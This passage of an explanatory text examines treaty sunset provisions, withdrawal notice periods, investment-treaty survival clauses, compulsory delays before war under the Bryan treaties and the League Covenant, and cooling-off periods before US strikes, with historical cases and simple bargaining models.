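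By agreeing to the extension, the non-nuclear states also gave up their best bargaining tool, the power to refuse to renew the treaty. In return, they obtained stronger reviews, a commitment to complete a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Governments finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. Members still hold review conferences, but those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

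### The Iran deal's staged expiry

In the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. The limits had different end dates.

| Approximate years after the deal began | What was due to end |
|---|---|
| 5 | The UN arms embargo |
| 8 | UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme |
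| 10 | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, and the power to restore UN sanctions |
| 15 | The limits on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much it could keep |
| 20 | Monitoring of centrifuge production |
| 25 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

Critics argued that Iran only had to wait, since it could lawfully expand its programme once the main limits expired. Defenders replied that Iran would not have accepted permanent limits, and that 15 years of restraint was better than none. Neither view was tested, because Trump, who objected to the end dates among other things, took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

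Under the procedure known as snapback, UN sanctions on Iran would return if a party complained of serious non-compliance and the Security Council did not pass a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally have protected Iran by vetoing new sanctions, but a veto of this resolution could only help bring the sanctions back.

The power to restore UN sanctions on Iran, known as snapback, was due to lapse on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not meet these conditions, and the three countries triggered snapback on 28 August. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions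 returned at the end of the month.

The end date helps to explain why the Europeans acted when they did. A government that can punish a breach at any time can wait while it negotiates, but within weeks the Europeans would have lost the power to restore sanctions. Iran, Russia and China called the restored sanctions void and declared in October that the Council's resolution had expired on schedule. Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it could not make those governments enforce them.

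### New START's final day

New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It had a ten-year term that the two governments could extend once, by up to five years. They did so in 2021, two days before it would have ended. They could not extend it again, so they needed a new agreement, and a new treaty would have required the approval of two thirds of the US Senate.

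Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits. The US State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but found no sign of a large build-up.

This pattern only partly fits backward induction. Cooperation on inspections broke down well before the end, but the war in Ukraine is a more obvious cause than the end date. The limits largely held. Neither country could have gained much by cheating near the end, because building and deploying weapons takes years and the other side would have responded.

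In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called it a good idea, but the two governments made no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump said he wanted experts to work on a new and better treaty instead of extending the old one. The following week Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Restraint on both sides was then voluntary and not subject to inspections.

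### Duties that outlast their sunset

Anti-dumping duties, which many governments use as an easier substitute for safeguards, also have a sunset provision. Under WTO rules, a government must end a duty after five years unless it finds that dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur. The duty lapses by default on paper, but it stays in force during the review, and the government has to forecast what would happen without it.

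American practice makes that forecast easy to reach. The Commerce Department normally concludes that dumping is likely if exporters kept dumping while the duty was in force. It normally concludes the same if they stopped exporting, or if they stopped dumping but sold much less, since either suggests that they can't compete at fair prices. To avoid all three situations, a foreign firm has to keep up its sales without dumping, despite the duty.

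In a dispute that reached the WTO's Appellate Body in 2004, Argentina counted more than 200 sunset reviews in which American producers had taken part, and the US Commerce Department had found in every one that dumping was likely to continue or recur. The Appellate Body did not accept that these figures alone proved Commerce's policy unlawful. A separate agency, the International Trade Commission, must also forecast whether injury is likely, and it sometimes ends a duty that Commerce would have kept.

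If no American producer responds to the notice of a review, Commerce ends the duty without making a forecast. Many old duties disappeared this way in the first round of reviews, between 1998 and 2000, when roughly half of the duties under review ended. If an industry still wants protection, a duty can last for decades. The American duty on Japanese steel strand, which is used to reinforce concrete, dates from 1978 and was still in force more than 40 years later.

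The EU requires more of its producers, who must request a review and supply evidence that dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur, or the duty lapses. Safeguards have a stricter limit because they cannot run past a maximum term, even if injury is forecast to continue or recur. The EU's steel safeguard reached that term in June 2026.

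## Withdrawal with notice in arms control and investment treaties

A withdrawal clause, unlike a sunset provision, lets one party leave for good at a time it chooses, usually after a notice period. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book on treaty design, the average international agreement has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause.

### Supreme interests

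The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests except underground, set the pattern for withdrawal clauses in arms control treaties. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same notice period but also requires the withdrawing state to describe the events and notify the UN Security Council. The main Soviet-American treaties used the same formula with six months' notice.

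The leaving state judges for itself whether its circumstances meet the high threshold for withdrawal, so the exit is less conditional than it looks. The lawyer Abram Chayes made this point in 1972, as Helfer (2005) notes in *Exiting Treaties*. The duty to give reasons still has some effect, because other governments can dispute a stated grievance or offer to remove it.

A withdrawing state stays bound by the treaty until the notice period ends. Until then, the other members can prepare their own forces or try to persuade it to stay, and inspectors can keep working.

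Suppose a treaty bans two rivals from producing a missile but allows them to plan for production, which takes nine months. One plans quietly, then gives six months' notice of withdrawal. If the other starts planning that day, it can begin production three months after its rival. With three months' notice, it would begin six months after. If its rival had instead started production in secret and gone undetected for a year, it would begin 21 months after. Even a short notice period therefore removes most of the advantage of surprise, provided the withdrawing state keeps to the treaty until the period ends.

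### Six withdrawals

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory.

| Treaty and leaving state | Notice | During the wait | Result |
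|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, North Korea | 12 March 1993, three months | Talks with the United States | North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect |
| NPT, North Korea | 10 January 2003, one day | No time for talks | First nuclear test in October 2006 |
| ABM, United States | 13 December 2001, six months | The United States and Russia agreed to cut deployed warheads | The United States started work on interceptor silos in Alaska two days after leaving |
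| INF, United States | 2 February 2019, six months | Both sides suspended their obligations | The United States tested a previously banned missile 16 days after leaving |
| Open Skies, United States | 22 May 2020, six months | The members held a conference | Russia left in December 2021 |
| Ottawa Convention, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland | June to August 2025, six months | No government changed its mind | All five had left by late February 2026 |

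North Korea gave its first notice after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, demanded access to two places where it suspected nuclear waste was hidden. The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, and American diplomats met North Korean representatives in New York. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

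That bargain collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, then announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The NPT has no rule for suspending a notice period and resuming it ten years later, and its members have never settled whether North Korea is still a party. A rule that a suspended notice lapses would have given them another three months' notice, though North Korea might have ignored it.

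The American withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties offered less opportunity for persuasion. President Bush wanted a missile defence that the ABM Treaty forbade, and Russia could not offer him a substitute. The United States accused Russia of deploying a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, and Russia denied it. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply before giving formal notice of withdrawal. The INF Treaty allowed research but not flight tests, so the United States could lawfully prepare its own missile and test it soon after leaving.

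Under the Open Skies Treaty, a state can leave without citing its supreme interests, but the members must hold a conference between 30 and 60 days after the notice to consider the effects. The Trump administration complained that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Several European governments shared the complaint but wanted to keep the treaty. The United States withdrew despite the conference. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their photographs to the United States, and it left too when it did not get the assurances it wanted.

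The Ottawa Convention's rule for states at war has an older parallel. Helfer notes that under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, a state that gives notice during a conflict stays bound until peace has been concluded and the people the conventions protect have been released and returned. The Ottawa rule depends on whether the state is at war on the day the six months end, so a state that gives notice in peacetime cannot be certain it will be able to leave then. For example, a Russian attack in November 2025 would have kept Estonia in the convention.

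Of these states, only North Korea in 1993 changed course during the notice period, and it wanted things that the United States could provide. Similarly, the United States gave notice in 1965 that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which capped what airlines owed to passengers killed or injured in crashes, but withdrew the notice after airlines accepted a much higher cap. A notice period helps most when the state giving notice wants better terms rather than an exit. However, these cases are mostly famous departures and do not include governments that others persuaded not to give notice.

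### Iran's threat to leave the NPT

Iran had taken no formal step to leave the NPT by late November 2026. The United States and Israel had attacked it on 28 February, and in September a group of lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the country was undecided and its choice would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026).

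In November the head of the national security committee in Iran's parliament said that members could pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided, as Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026) reported. A foreign ministry spokesman said that the ministry had received no such decision and that Iran remained a party to the treaty, according to Vesti.az (2026).

If Iran gave notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could cite the American strikes on its enrichment plants in June 2025 as extraordinary events, and the withdrawal clause gives nobody the power to overrule that claim. While it is undecided, Iran can use the threat of withdrawal to bargain without starting the three-month notice period. Giving notice would make the threat more credible, but it would also give the United States and Israel a deadline and perhaps a reason to attack again.

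### Treaties without a withdrawal clause

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not leave a treaty that has no terms on ending or withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that withdraws on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. Lawyers still disagree about which treaties meet these conditions and whether the rule binds states outside the Vienna Convention.

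In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN committee that monitors the covenant replied that no member could leave. Indonesia had left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies had left the World Health Organization in the 1950s.

Helfer finds that these states all returned within a few years and accepted the official position that they had only temporarily stopped participating. Some paid part of the dues for the years they had missed. In his view, this casts doubt on whether prohibiting withdrawal promotes cooperation, because the rule did not stop these states from leaving. It may have made returning easier, however, since a state that never legally left does not have to ask for readmission or renegotiate its terms.

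### How often states leave, and on what terms

Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals over a 60-year period in which there were 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a treaty about once every ten days. Relative to the growing number of ratifications, the rate of withdrawal has been stable or slightly falling. Older treaties lose members more often, which suggests that many withdrawals are routine. For example, some labour and shipping treaties require a state to leave the old version when it joins the new one.

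The total includes such technical exits alongside dramatic ones, so it is a poor measure of how often states abandon a commitment they dislike. It also leaves out notices that governments retracted before they took effect, including the American notice on the Warsaw Convention and other cases in which a threat to leave succeeded.

Negotiators seem to adjust the notice period to the problem. If states need a common technical standard, a member that leaves hurts mainly itself, and a short notice period does little harm. If each state would gain by leaving the effort to others, as with reducing pollution, a quick exit is more tempting and more damaging. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements and found longer notice periods where states had stronger incentives to cheat.

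A long notice period makes it harder for a state to leave, but also protects it from others leaving suddenly. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, tested which effect matters more to governments deciding whether to sign. Using data on 619 environmental agreements, mainly from 2004 to 2014, they found that states were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods.

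Few agreements had such long periods, and negotiators may have put them in treaties that were attractive for other reasons. Peacock and colleagues also found that states preferred the type of withdrawal clause they had signed most often. They attribute this partly to government lawyers, who look more expert if they approve what they approved last time. If so, some of the variation in withdrawal clauses reflects habit more than the problem a treaty is meant to solve.

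### Membership and compliance

The usual argument is that easy exit attracts more members but makes them less reliable. Evidence from environmental treaties goes against the claim that it attracts more members, at least for notice periods, because governments preferred longer ones. They may still want some way to leave, since a twelve-month wait is very different from having no exit.

Helfer adds that a strict withdrawal clause can screen out governments that doubt they will comply, because they are less likely to join a treaty they cannot easily leave. The treaty then starts with fewer but more committed members. A looser clause is useful later because members that would otherwise habitually violate the treaty can leave.

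Withdrawal can make compliance rates misleading. Suppose 10 of a treaty's 100 members break its rules. If they all leave, compliance among the members rises from 90 to 100 percent, although all 100 states behave as before. Finland, which has withdrawn from the landmine ban convention, can now lay mines without breaking it, while most members regard Ukraine as a violator. Judged by violations alone, the convention would look better with Finland outside it, but the ban would protect fewer people.

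*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) models governments that are unsure what domestic policies they will want in future. In the model, the chance that a partner will leave depends on how deep the agreement is. The possibility of exit lowers the best initial depth, but never so far that nobody would ever leave. These results are compatible with the insurance argument, which holds that exits allow deeper promises, because the two make different comparisons. The model compares a world in which partners may leave with one in which they never do, while the insurance argument compares treaties with and without a lawful way out. Banning withdrawal does not ensure that nobody leaves, as Indonesia and North Korea showed.

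### Obligations that survive withdrawal

A state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect, as Helfer (2010) explains in *Exiting Custom*. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed this for the NPT. It also encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to require buyers to return it if they left the treaty. Otherwise a state could acquire reactors and fuel as a member, give three months' notice, and use them for weapons.

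Investment treaties go further with survival clauses, which keep obligations in force for years after a party has left. Under these treaties, governments promise foreign investors fair treatment and usually let them bring claims to arbitration. A company that has built a power station cannot move it if the government gives notice. Suppose a wind farm costs €100 million and earns €10 million a year. With one year's notice and no survival clause, the treaty protects only €10 million of revenue after the notice. A 20-year survival clause extends that protection to €210 million, more than twice what the wind farm cost.

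The Energy Charter Treaty, which took effect in 1998, lets a member give notice of withdrawal once it has belonged for five years. The withdrawal takes effect a year later. Investments made in the country before then keep the treaty's protection for another 20 years, while later ones get none.

Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty at the start of 2016. That same month it refused the British company Rockhopper permission to produce oil from a field off its Adriatic coast. Rockhopper was still able to bring a claim under the treaty in 2017, and in 2022 a tribunal awarded it €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons concerning one of the arbitrators, and Rockhopper began a new case.

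France, Germany and Poland left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2023, and Britain and the EU followed in 2025, largely because it protects coal, oil and gas projects. The EU's obligations to existing investors run until June 2045. A reform that members negotiated in 2022 would have let the EU and Britain end protection for existing fossil fuel investments after about ten years if they stayed. On paper, leaving kept those investments protected for longer than staying would have. Governments left anyway, some because they thought the reform was too weak or didn't expect enough members to ratify it.

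### Cancelling a survival clause

The survival clause binds a government that withdraws on its own, but the governments on both sides can agree to remove it. The Czech Republic, for example, agreed with several partners to delete the survival clauses from their bilateral investment treaties before ending the treaties. In 2020, 23 EU members signed an agreement that ended their investment treaties with each other and the survival clauses in them.

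The Energy Charter Treaty is harder to undo this way because it has members outside the EU. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the treaty's arbitration clause does not cover disputes between an EU investor and an EU member state. In June 2024 the EU and all its members except Hungary declared that the survival clause could not support such claims either. They also settled the text of an agreement among themselves to confirm this.

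EU member states argue that they can agree among themselves not to apply the Energy Charter Treaty's sunset clause, because states made the treaty and can change it for their own relations. General treaty law allows some members to do this if they do not harm other members' rights or defeat the treaty's purpose. Investors reply that the clause exists to stop governments from withdrawing protection after investors have spent their money, and that the treaty bars later agreements from reducing that protection. Most arbitral tribunals have rejected the EU's objections to cases brought by EU investors against member states. In 2024, a US appeals court held that American courts could hear investors' requests to enforce awards against Spain.

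In Hart's example, the plant and the mine could change their contract only if both agreed, so each could protect itself by refusing. An investor has no such veto, because it is not a party to the treaty. If governments can cancel a survival clause together, it protects investors only while at least one of them wants to keep it. Investors from outside the EU are in a stronger position, since their governments have not agreed to cancel the clause. A Japanese company that built a solar plant in Spain before Spain left the treaty in April 2025 can rely on the clause until 2045.

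## Compulsory delay before war

A notice period makes a state wait before it leaves a treaty. In the early twentieth century, many governments also agreed to wait before going to war. William Jennings Bryan, the American secretary of state from 1913 to 1915, negotiated treaties that made both sides wait for an investigation but left them free to fight afterwards. He had earlier proposed a similar plan for labour disputes.

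### The Bryan treaties

The UK Treaty Series' *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1914) sets out the usual procedure. When diplomacy fails, the two governments must refer their dispute to a five-member standing commission. Each government chooses one of its own citizens and one person from a third country, and the two governments choose the fifth member together. The commission has a year to report from the day it declares its investigation open, unless both governments agree to change the limit. Neither side may declare war or begin hostilities before the commission reports, but afterwards each may act as it chooses, regardless of the findings.

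A government could not avoid the wait by leaving the treaty, which stayed in force for five years and then until 12 months after one side gave notice to end it.

Earlier arbitration treaties usually excluded disputes over honour, independence and vital interests, which were the ones most likely to cause a war. Bryan thought governments would insist on these exceptions as long as the result was binding. His treaties therefore covered every kind of dispute and made the result advisory.

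He expected an inquiry to separate disputed facts from questions of honour, and a year's wait to let tempers cool and public opinion turn towards a settlement. A case from 1904 fits this reasoning. A Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. British officials talked of using force. According to *Arbitration, Mediation, and Conciliation*, anger subsided once Russia proposed an international inquiry, and Russia paid damages after the inquiry reported.

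A government might hesitate to ask for an inquiry because the request could look like cowardice. Bryan wanted commissions to be able to offer their services unprompted, but the British treaty allows this only if all five members agree. The treaty also sets no penalty for a government that attacks early. The international lawyer James Brown Scott (1919) considered this a strength, since the treaties relied on public opinion instead of physical force.

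Walker's *Story of Mr. Bryan's Efforts to Promote World Peace* lists 30 treaties signed between August 1913 and October 1914, including those with Britain, France, Russia, Italy and China. *Arbitration, Mediation, and Conciliation* counts 29, of which 20 were ratified. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Belgium accepted the principle but did not sign treaties. Japan was in a dispute with the United States over California's laws on foreigners, and Colombia was waiting for the United States to ratify another treaty.

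The countries most likely to fight the United States were thus mostly outside the system. When a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, Bryan wanted an international commission to investigate. President Woodrow Wilson preferred to send Germany a firmer note, and Bryan resigned. The United States went to war with Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1917.

Bryan's first five treaties, all with Central American states, also restricted military increases during the inquiry. Under the one reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Advancement of the Cause of General Peace with Nicaragua* (1914), neither side could increase its military or naval programme unless a third power threatened it. In that case it had to tell the other side, which was then free to increase its own. European governments objected to this clause, and the Senate removed it from all five treaties, which left governments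 free to prepare for war during the year of delay.

The treaty with Chile proved useful long after Bryan's death. In September 1976 a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, an exiled Chilean politician, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt. The United Nations' *Dispute concerning responsibility for the deaths of Letelier and Moffitt* (1992) records that the United States invoked the 1914 treaty in January 1989. The following year Chile agreed to pay compensation without admitting liability, and the two governments asked the commission to decide only the amount. In January 1992 it set the sum at $2,611,892, applying the same rules as if Chile were liable. The treaty helped Chile pay without losing face, but since nobody expected the two countries to fight, the case offers little evidence about whether delay prevents war.

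### Nine months under the League Covenant

The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, required all its members to wait before going to war. Under Article 12 of UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations* (1919), members had to submit any dispute "likely to lead to a rupture" to arbitration, a court or an inquiry by the League's Council. The Council had six months to report, and neither side could go to war until three months after the report, so members might have to wait up to nine months after submitting a dispute before they could lawfully go to war. Arbitrators and judges had to decide within a reasonable time but had no fixed deadline.

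The Bryan treaties had no equivalent to the final three months; they left both sides free to act as soon as the commission reported. The three months gave the losing government time to accept the result and other governments time to press it to do so.

Article 13 required members to carry out awards and judgments, and barred war against a member that complied. Under Article 15, either side could start a Council inquiry without the other's consent. If the Council's report was unanimous, not counting the parties' votes, members could not go to war with a party that followed its recommendations. Article 16 treated a war that broke these rules as an act of war against every member. The others had to cut off trade and financial relations at once, but the Council could only recommend the use of force.

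These rules left several kinds of war lawful after the wait.

| Result of the procedure | Could a member go to war three months later? |
|---|---|
| The other side obeyed an award or judgment | No |
| The other side ignored an award or judgment | Yes |
| The other side followed a unanimous Council report | No |
| The other side rejected a unanimous Council report | Yes |
| The Council reported without unanimity | Yes, either side could |
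| The Council found that the matter fell within one side's domestic jurisdiction | Article 15 did not forbid it |

A government planning a war could therefore prevent a unanimous report with the support of just one Council member. Article 10 separately obliged members to respect each other's territory, but a government could claim to be defending its rights rather than seeking conquest.

The Kellogg-Briand Pact was signed in August 1928 and took effect in July 1929, according to the University of Oslo's *Kellog-Briand Pact* (1928). Its parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy and promised to settle disputes only by peaceful means, so an attack was unlawful even after a waiting period. Time reported in 1928 that Bryan's treaties seemed to have become less important beside the new pact, and that Secretary of State Frank Kellogg renewed them as a matter of routine.

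Bryan had believed that governments would accept a compulsory inquiry only if they kept the right to fight afterwards. The pact did not preserve that right, but governments signed it anyway, probably in part because it contained no sanctions and let each of them judge its own claim of self-defence. Germany, Italy and Japan ratified it (the U.S. government's *Treaty between the United States and other Powers* (1929)). After approving the pact, the US Senate turned next to funding naval cruisers, according to the Gustavus Quarterly's *FOCUS IN/ON*. The UN Charter of 1945 kept the pact's prohibition on war and extended it to the threat or use of force, with exceptions for self-defence and for action authorised by the Security Council.

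### Greece and Bulgaria, 1925

On 19 October 1925 Greek and Bulgarian guards exchanged fire at a border post, and two Greeks died. Greek troops invaded Bulgaria three days later. Bulgaria told its forces to offer little resistance and appealed to the League. On 23 October the French statesman Aristide Briand, presiding over the Council, urged both governments to stop fighting. Greece called off an attack on the town of Petrich that it had planned for the next morning.

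The Council met in Paris on 26 October and gave both sides 24 hours to order their troops back and 60 hours to finish withdrawing them. British, French and Italian officers observed the withdrawal, and the Greeks left on time. An inquiry found that Greece had acted on exaggerated reports of a Bulgarian offensive. It recommended compensation of about £45,000, which Greece paid.

This is the best case for delay, since a false report had set off the invasion and a few days were enough to correct it. But the nine-month procedure was never used. The Council acted under Article 11, which let it respond to any threat of war, and by then Greek troops had already crossed the border. The great powers also agreed with one another and Greece was vulnerable to naval pressure, so it might have withdrawn even if the report had been true.

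### Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

On 18 September 1931 Japanese officers blew up a short section of a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in the Chinese region of Manchuria. They blamed Chinese soldiers, and the Japanese army had occupied the city by the next day. China appealed to the League under Article 11, which required unanimity, so in October Japan blocked a resolution that set a date for its withdrawal. In December the Council agreed to send a commission of inquiry, which Japan had proposed.

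China invoked Article 15 in January 1932. When the commission, led by the Earl of Lytton, reached Manchuria in April, Japan had already set up a puppet state there, Manchukuo. The commission's report appeared in October. The League's Assembly, which had taken over the case, extended its six-month deadline and adopted its own report on 24 February 1933, 17 months after the explosion. Japan cast the only vote against, but its vote did not count because it was a party to the dispute. On 27 March, Japan gave notice that it would leave the League (Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*).

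Neither side formally declared war, and Japan described its campaign as self-defence. The League never found that Japan had resorted to war in breach of the Covenant, so the sanctions in Article 16 did not apply. The inquiry worked as Bryan had hoped. It established the facts, and foreign opinion turned against Japan. But Japan had staged the incident, so it was not acting on a misunderstanding that an inquiry could clear up, and it held the territory throughout.

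### Italy and Ethiopia, 1934 to 1935

Italian and Ethiopian troops fought at the wells of Walwal, near the border of Italian Somaliland, in December 1934. Ethiopia asked for arbitration under a 1928 treaty with Italy and took the matter to the League in January 1935. The Council left the two governments to negotiate. In March Ethiopia invoked Article 15, but in May the Council gave the parties until 25 August to settle by arbitration. On 3 September the arbitrators found neither side to blame for the clash.

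Benito Mussolini, the Italian dictator, had ordered preparations to conquer Ethiopia on 30 December 1934, before the League began to discuss the dispute. From February he sent well over 100,000 soldiers and their supplies to East Africa through the Suez Canal. Italy invaded on 3 October 1935, after the rainy season. According to the Office of the Historian, members of the Council found four days later that Italy had violated Article 12. League members imposed sanctions in November but did not stop oil exports, and Britain kept the canal open. Ethiopia's capital fell in May 1936, and the sanctions ended on 15 July.

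The months of procedure did not slow Italy down, since it needed most of that time to move its army and could not easily attack during the rains. While talks continued, Britain and France restricted arms sales to both sides. This hurt Ethiopia, which imported most of its modern weapons, far more than Italy, which had its own arms industry. Other governments could also put off hard decisions while arbitration was under way.

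Bryan's abandoned arms clause would not have solved this problem. It limited increases in military programmes but did not stop a government from moving existing troops, and Italy could have cited a threat from a third power to justify an increase. The stricter Gondra Treaty of 1923, among American states, barred the parties from mobilising, concentrating troops on the frontier or otherwise preparing for hostilities while a commission investigated. Italy was not a party, and such a rule requires someone to check that neither army moves.

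### When waiting makes war less likely

The bargaining theory of war, which James Fearon set out in 1995, helps explain the three outcomes. Fearon argues that because war destroys things both sides value, some settlement should be better for both than fighting. A theory of war therefore has to explain why they fail to reach one.

Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute land worth 100 points. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, which would do 10 points of damage to each side. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 points from fighting and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 points is better for both than war.

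If B wrongly believes that A has only a 30 percent chance of winning, B expects 60 points from a war. A still wants at least 50, and no division of the land gives both sides what they want. A delay may prevent this war if B learns enough in the meantime to raise its estimate of A's chances to 40 percent or more, which makes a settlement possible.

However, a commission usually investigates who fired first or where a border runs, and governments keep their war plans and the state of their armies secret. An inquiry is therefore better at correcting mistakes about an incident, as in the Dogger Bank and Greek cases, than mistakes about military strength.

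Waiting can also cause a war that would not otherwise happen. Suppose both sides know the true odds, but A can use nine months of delay to raise its chance of winning from 60 to 85 percent. A would then expect 75 points from a war, so it would reject any settlement that left B more than 25. B can expect 30 by fighting now, which gives it a reason to attack before the delay ends. A could promise not to exploit its new strength, but B could not enforce the promise. In this example, B has a reason to attack early if A's later chance of winning would exceed 80 percent.

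(Ethiopia did not attack early, though its position was getting worse. It had little hope of defeating Italy alone, and attacking first would have cost it the League's support.)

An advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. If a surprise attack adds 15 percentage points to either side's chance of winning, A expects 65 points from attacking first and B expects 45. No division of 100 points satisfies both, so each has a reason to attack before the other does. If surprise adds only 5 points, the figures fall to 55 and 35, and a settlement is possible again. With the 15-point advantage, a rule against hostilities gives little protection unless inspectors can detect preparations or outside powers will punish the attacker.

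Delay therefore helps most when a war would come from anger, error or missing information and neither side gains strength by waiting. It is harmful when one side can use the time to arm, or when a side that obeys the rule risks losing the advantage of striking first. Fearon's basic model leaves out anger, but researchers can test its effects more directly through bargaining experiments than through diplomatic history.

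### July 1914

Bryan cited European diplomats who believed that one more week would have prevented the First World War, and noted that his plan allowed 52 weeks. His newspaper, The Commoner, reprinted an August 1914 editorial suggesting that treaties like his between European states might have prevented the war.

Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July 1914 with a 48-hour deadline, rejected Serbia's offer to refer unresolved points to the Hague tribunal or the great powers, and declared war on 28 July. By 4 August, twelve days after the ultimatum, Russia, Germany, France and Britain were also at war. Some leaders seemed to want more time. Tsar Nicholas II cancelled a general mobilisation on 29 July after a message from the German emperor, then ordered it again the next day. Britain proposed mediation, and the German chancellor belatedly urged Austria-Hungary to stop at Belgrade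 and negotiate.

But Austria-Hungary had already waited almost four weeks after the assassination of its heir, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, on 28 June. It obtained Germany's support in early July and used the rest of the time to prepare its ultimatum, so it did not act in a first burst of anger.

Military timing was a larger obstacle to a long wait. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could bring its full army to the front, so every day of Russian mobilisation weakened the plan. German generals also expected Russia to be much stronger by 1917. A treaty that banned hostilities but allowed mobilisation would have required Germany to give up what it saw as its best chance of winning. A treaty that also banned mobilisation would have suited Germany better, but Germany would have had to trust reports that Russian reservists were still at home. Historians still disagree about how much of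 the war was due to deliberate choice and how much to miscalculation. Bryan's plan had a reasonable chance of preventing the war only if miscalculation played the larger part.

### How little the numbers can tell

There is almost no statistical evidence on compulsory delay before war. The Bryan treaties cannot provide any, because the United States rarely came close to war with the countries that ratified them. The League handled more disputes, but both sides completed the full wait in few of them, and its procedures changed from one case to the next.

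A larger sample would still have a selection problem. Governments are more willing to accept a delay when they don't expect to fight, so peace between them afterwards would not prove that the delay had worked. A fair comparison would need disputes that were equally dangerous at the start, some with a compulsory wait and some without.

Research on mediation offers a rough substitute for direct evidence on compulsory delay. In 2008 the political scientist Kyle Beardsley found that mediation lowered the risk of a renewed crisis in the short run but was associated with less stable peace later. One explanation is that outside pressure holds a settlement together and then fades. But a mediator does much more than make the parties wait, so the finding cannot separate the effect of waiting from that of pressure.

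## Cooling-off periods before strikes

Strikes offer better evidence on compulsory delay than wars do, because unions and employers negotiate thousands of contracts under laws that differ from place to place. In the United States, most of the waiting is imposed by two laws, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which covers most private employers, and the Railway Labor Act of 1926, which covers railways and, since 1936, airlines. During a wait, employees keep working on the old terms, and the employer may not lock them out (bar them from work to pressure their union). Neither law requires anyone to accept a contract when the wait ends.

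### Eighty days under the Taft-Hartley Act

A union or employer that wants to end or change a contract must give the other side 60 days' notice. LeRoy and Johnson note in *Death by Lethal Injunction* (2001) that the union may not strike during that time. It must also wait for the contract to expire. Most disputes involve no further delay.

The U.S. president can add a cooling-off period if a strike or lockout would affect much of an industry and, in the president's opinion, endanger national health or safety. The steps below follow the Congressional Research Service's *The UPS-Teamsters Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley’s National Emergency Provisions* (2023).

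| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the 80 days | A board of inquiry reports the facts to the president, and the Attorney General asks a federal court for an injunction |
| Day 0 | The court forbids the strike or lockout |
| Days 0 to 60 | The two sides must try to settle, with help from federal mediators |
| Day 60 | The board reports on where each side stands, including the employer's last offer |
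| Days 60 to 75 | Employees vote on that offer in a secret ballot |
| Days 75 to 80 | Officials certify the result, and the Attorney General asks the court to lift the injunction |
| Afterwards | If employees have rejected the offer, they may strike and the employer may lock them out |

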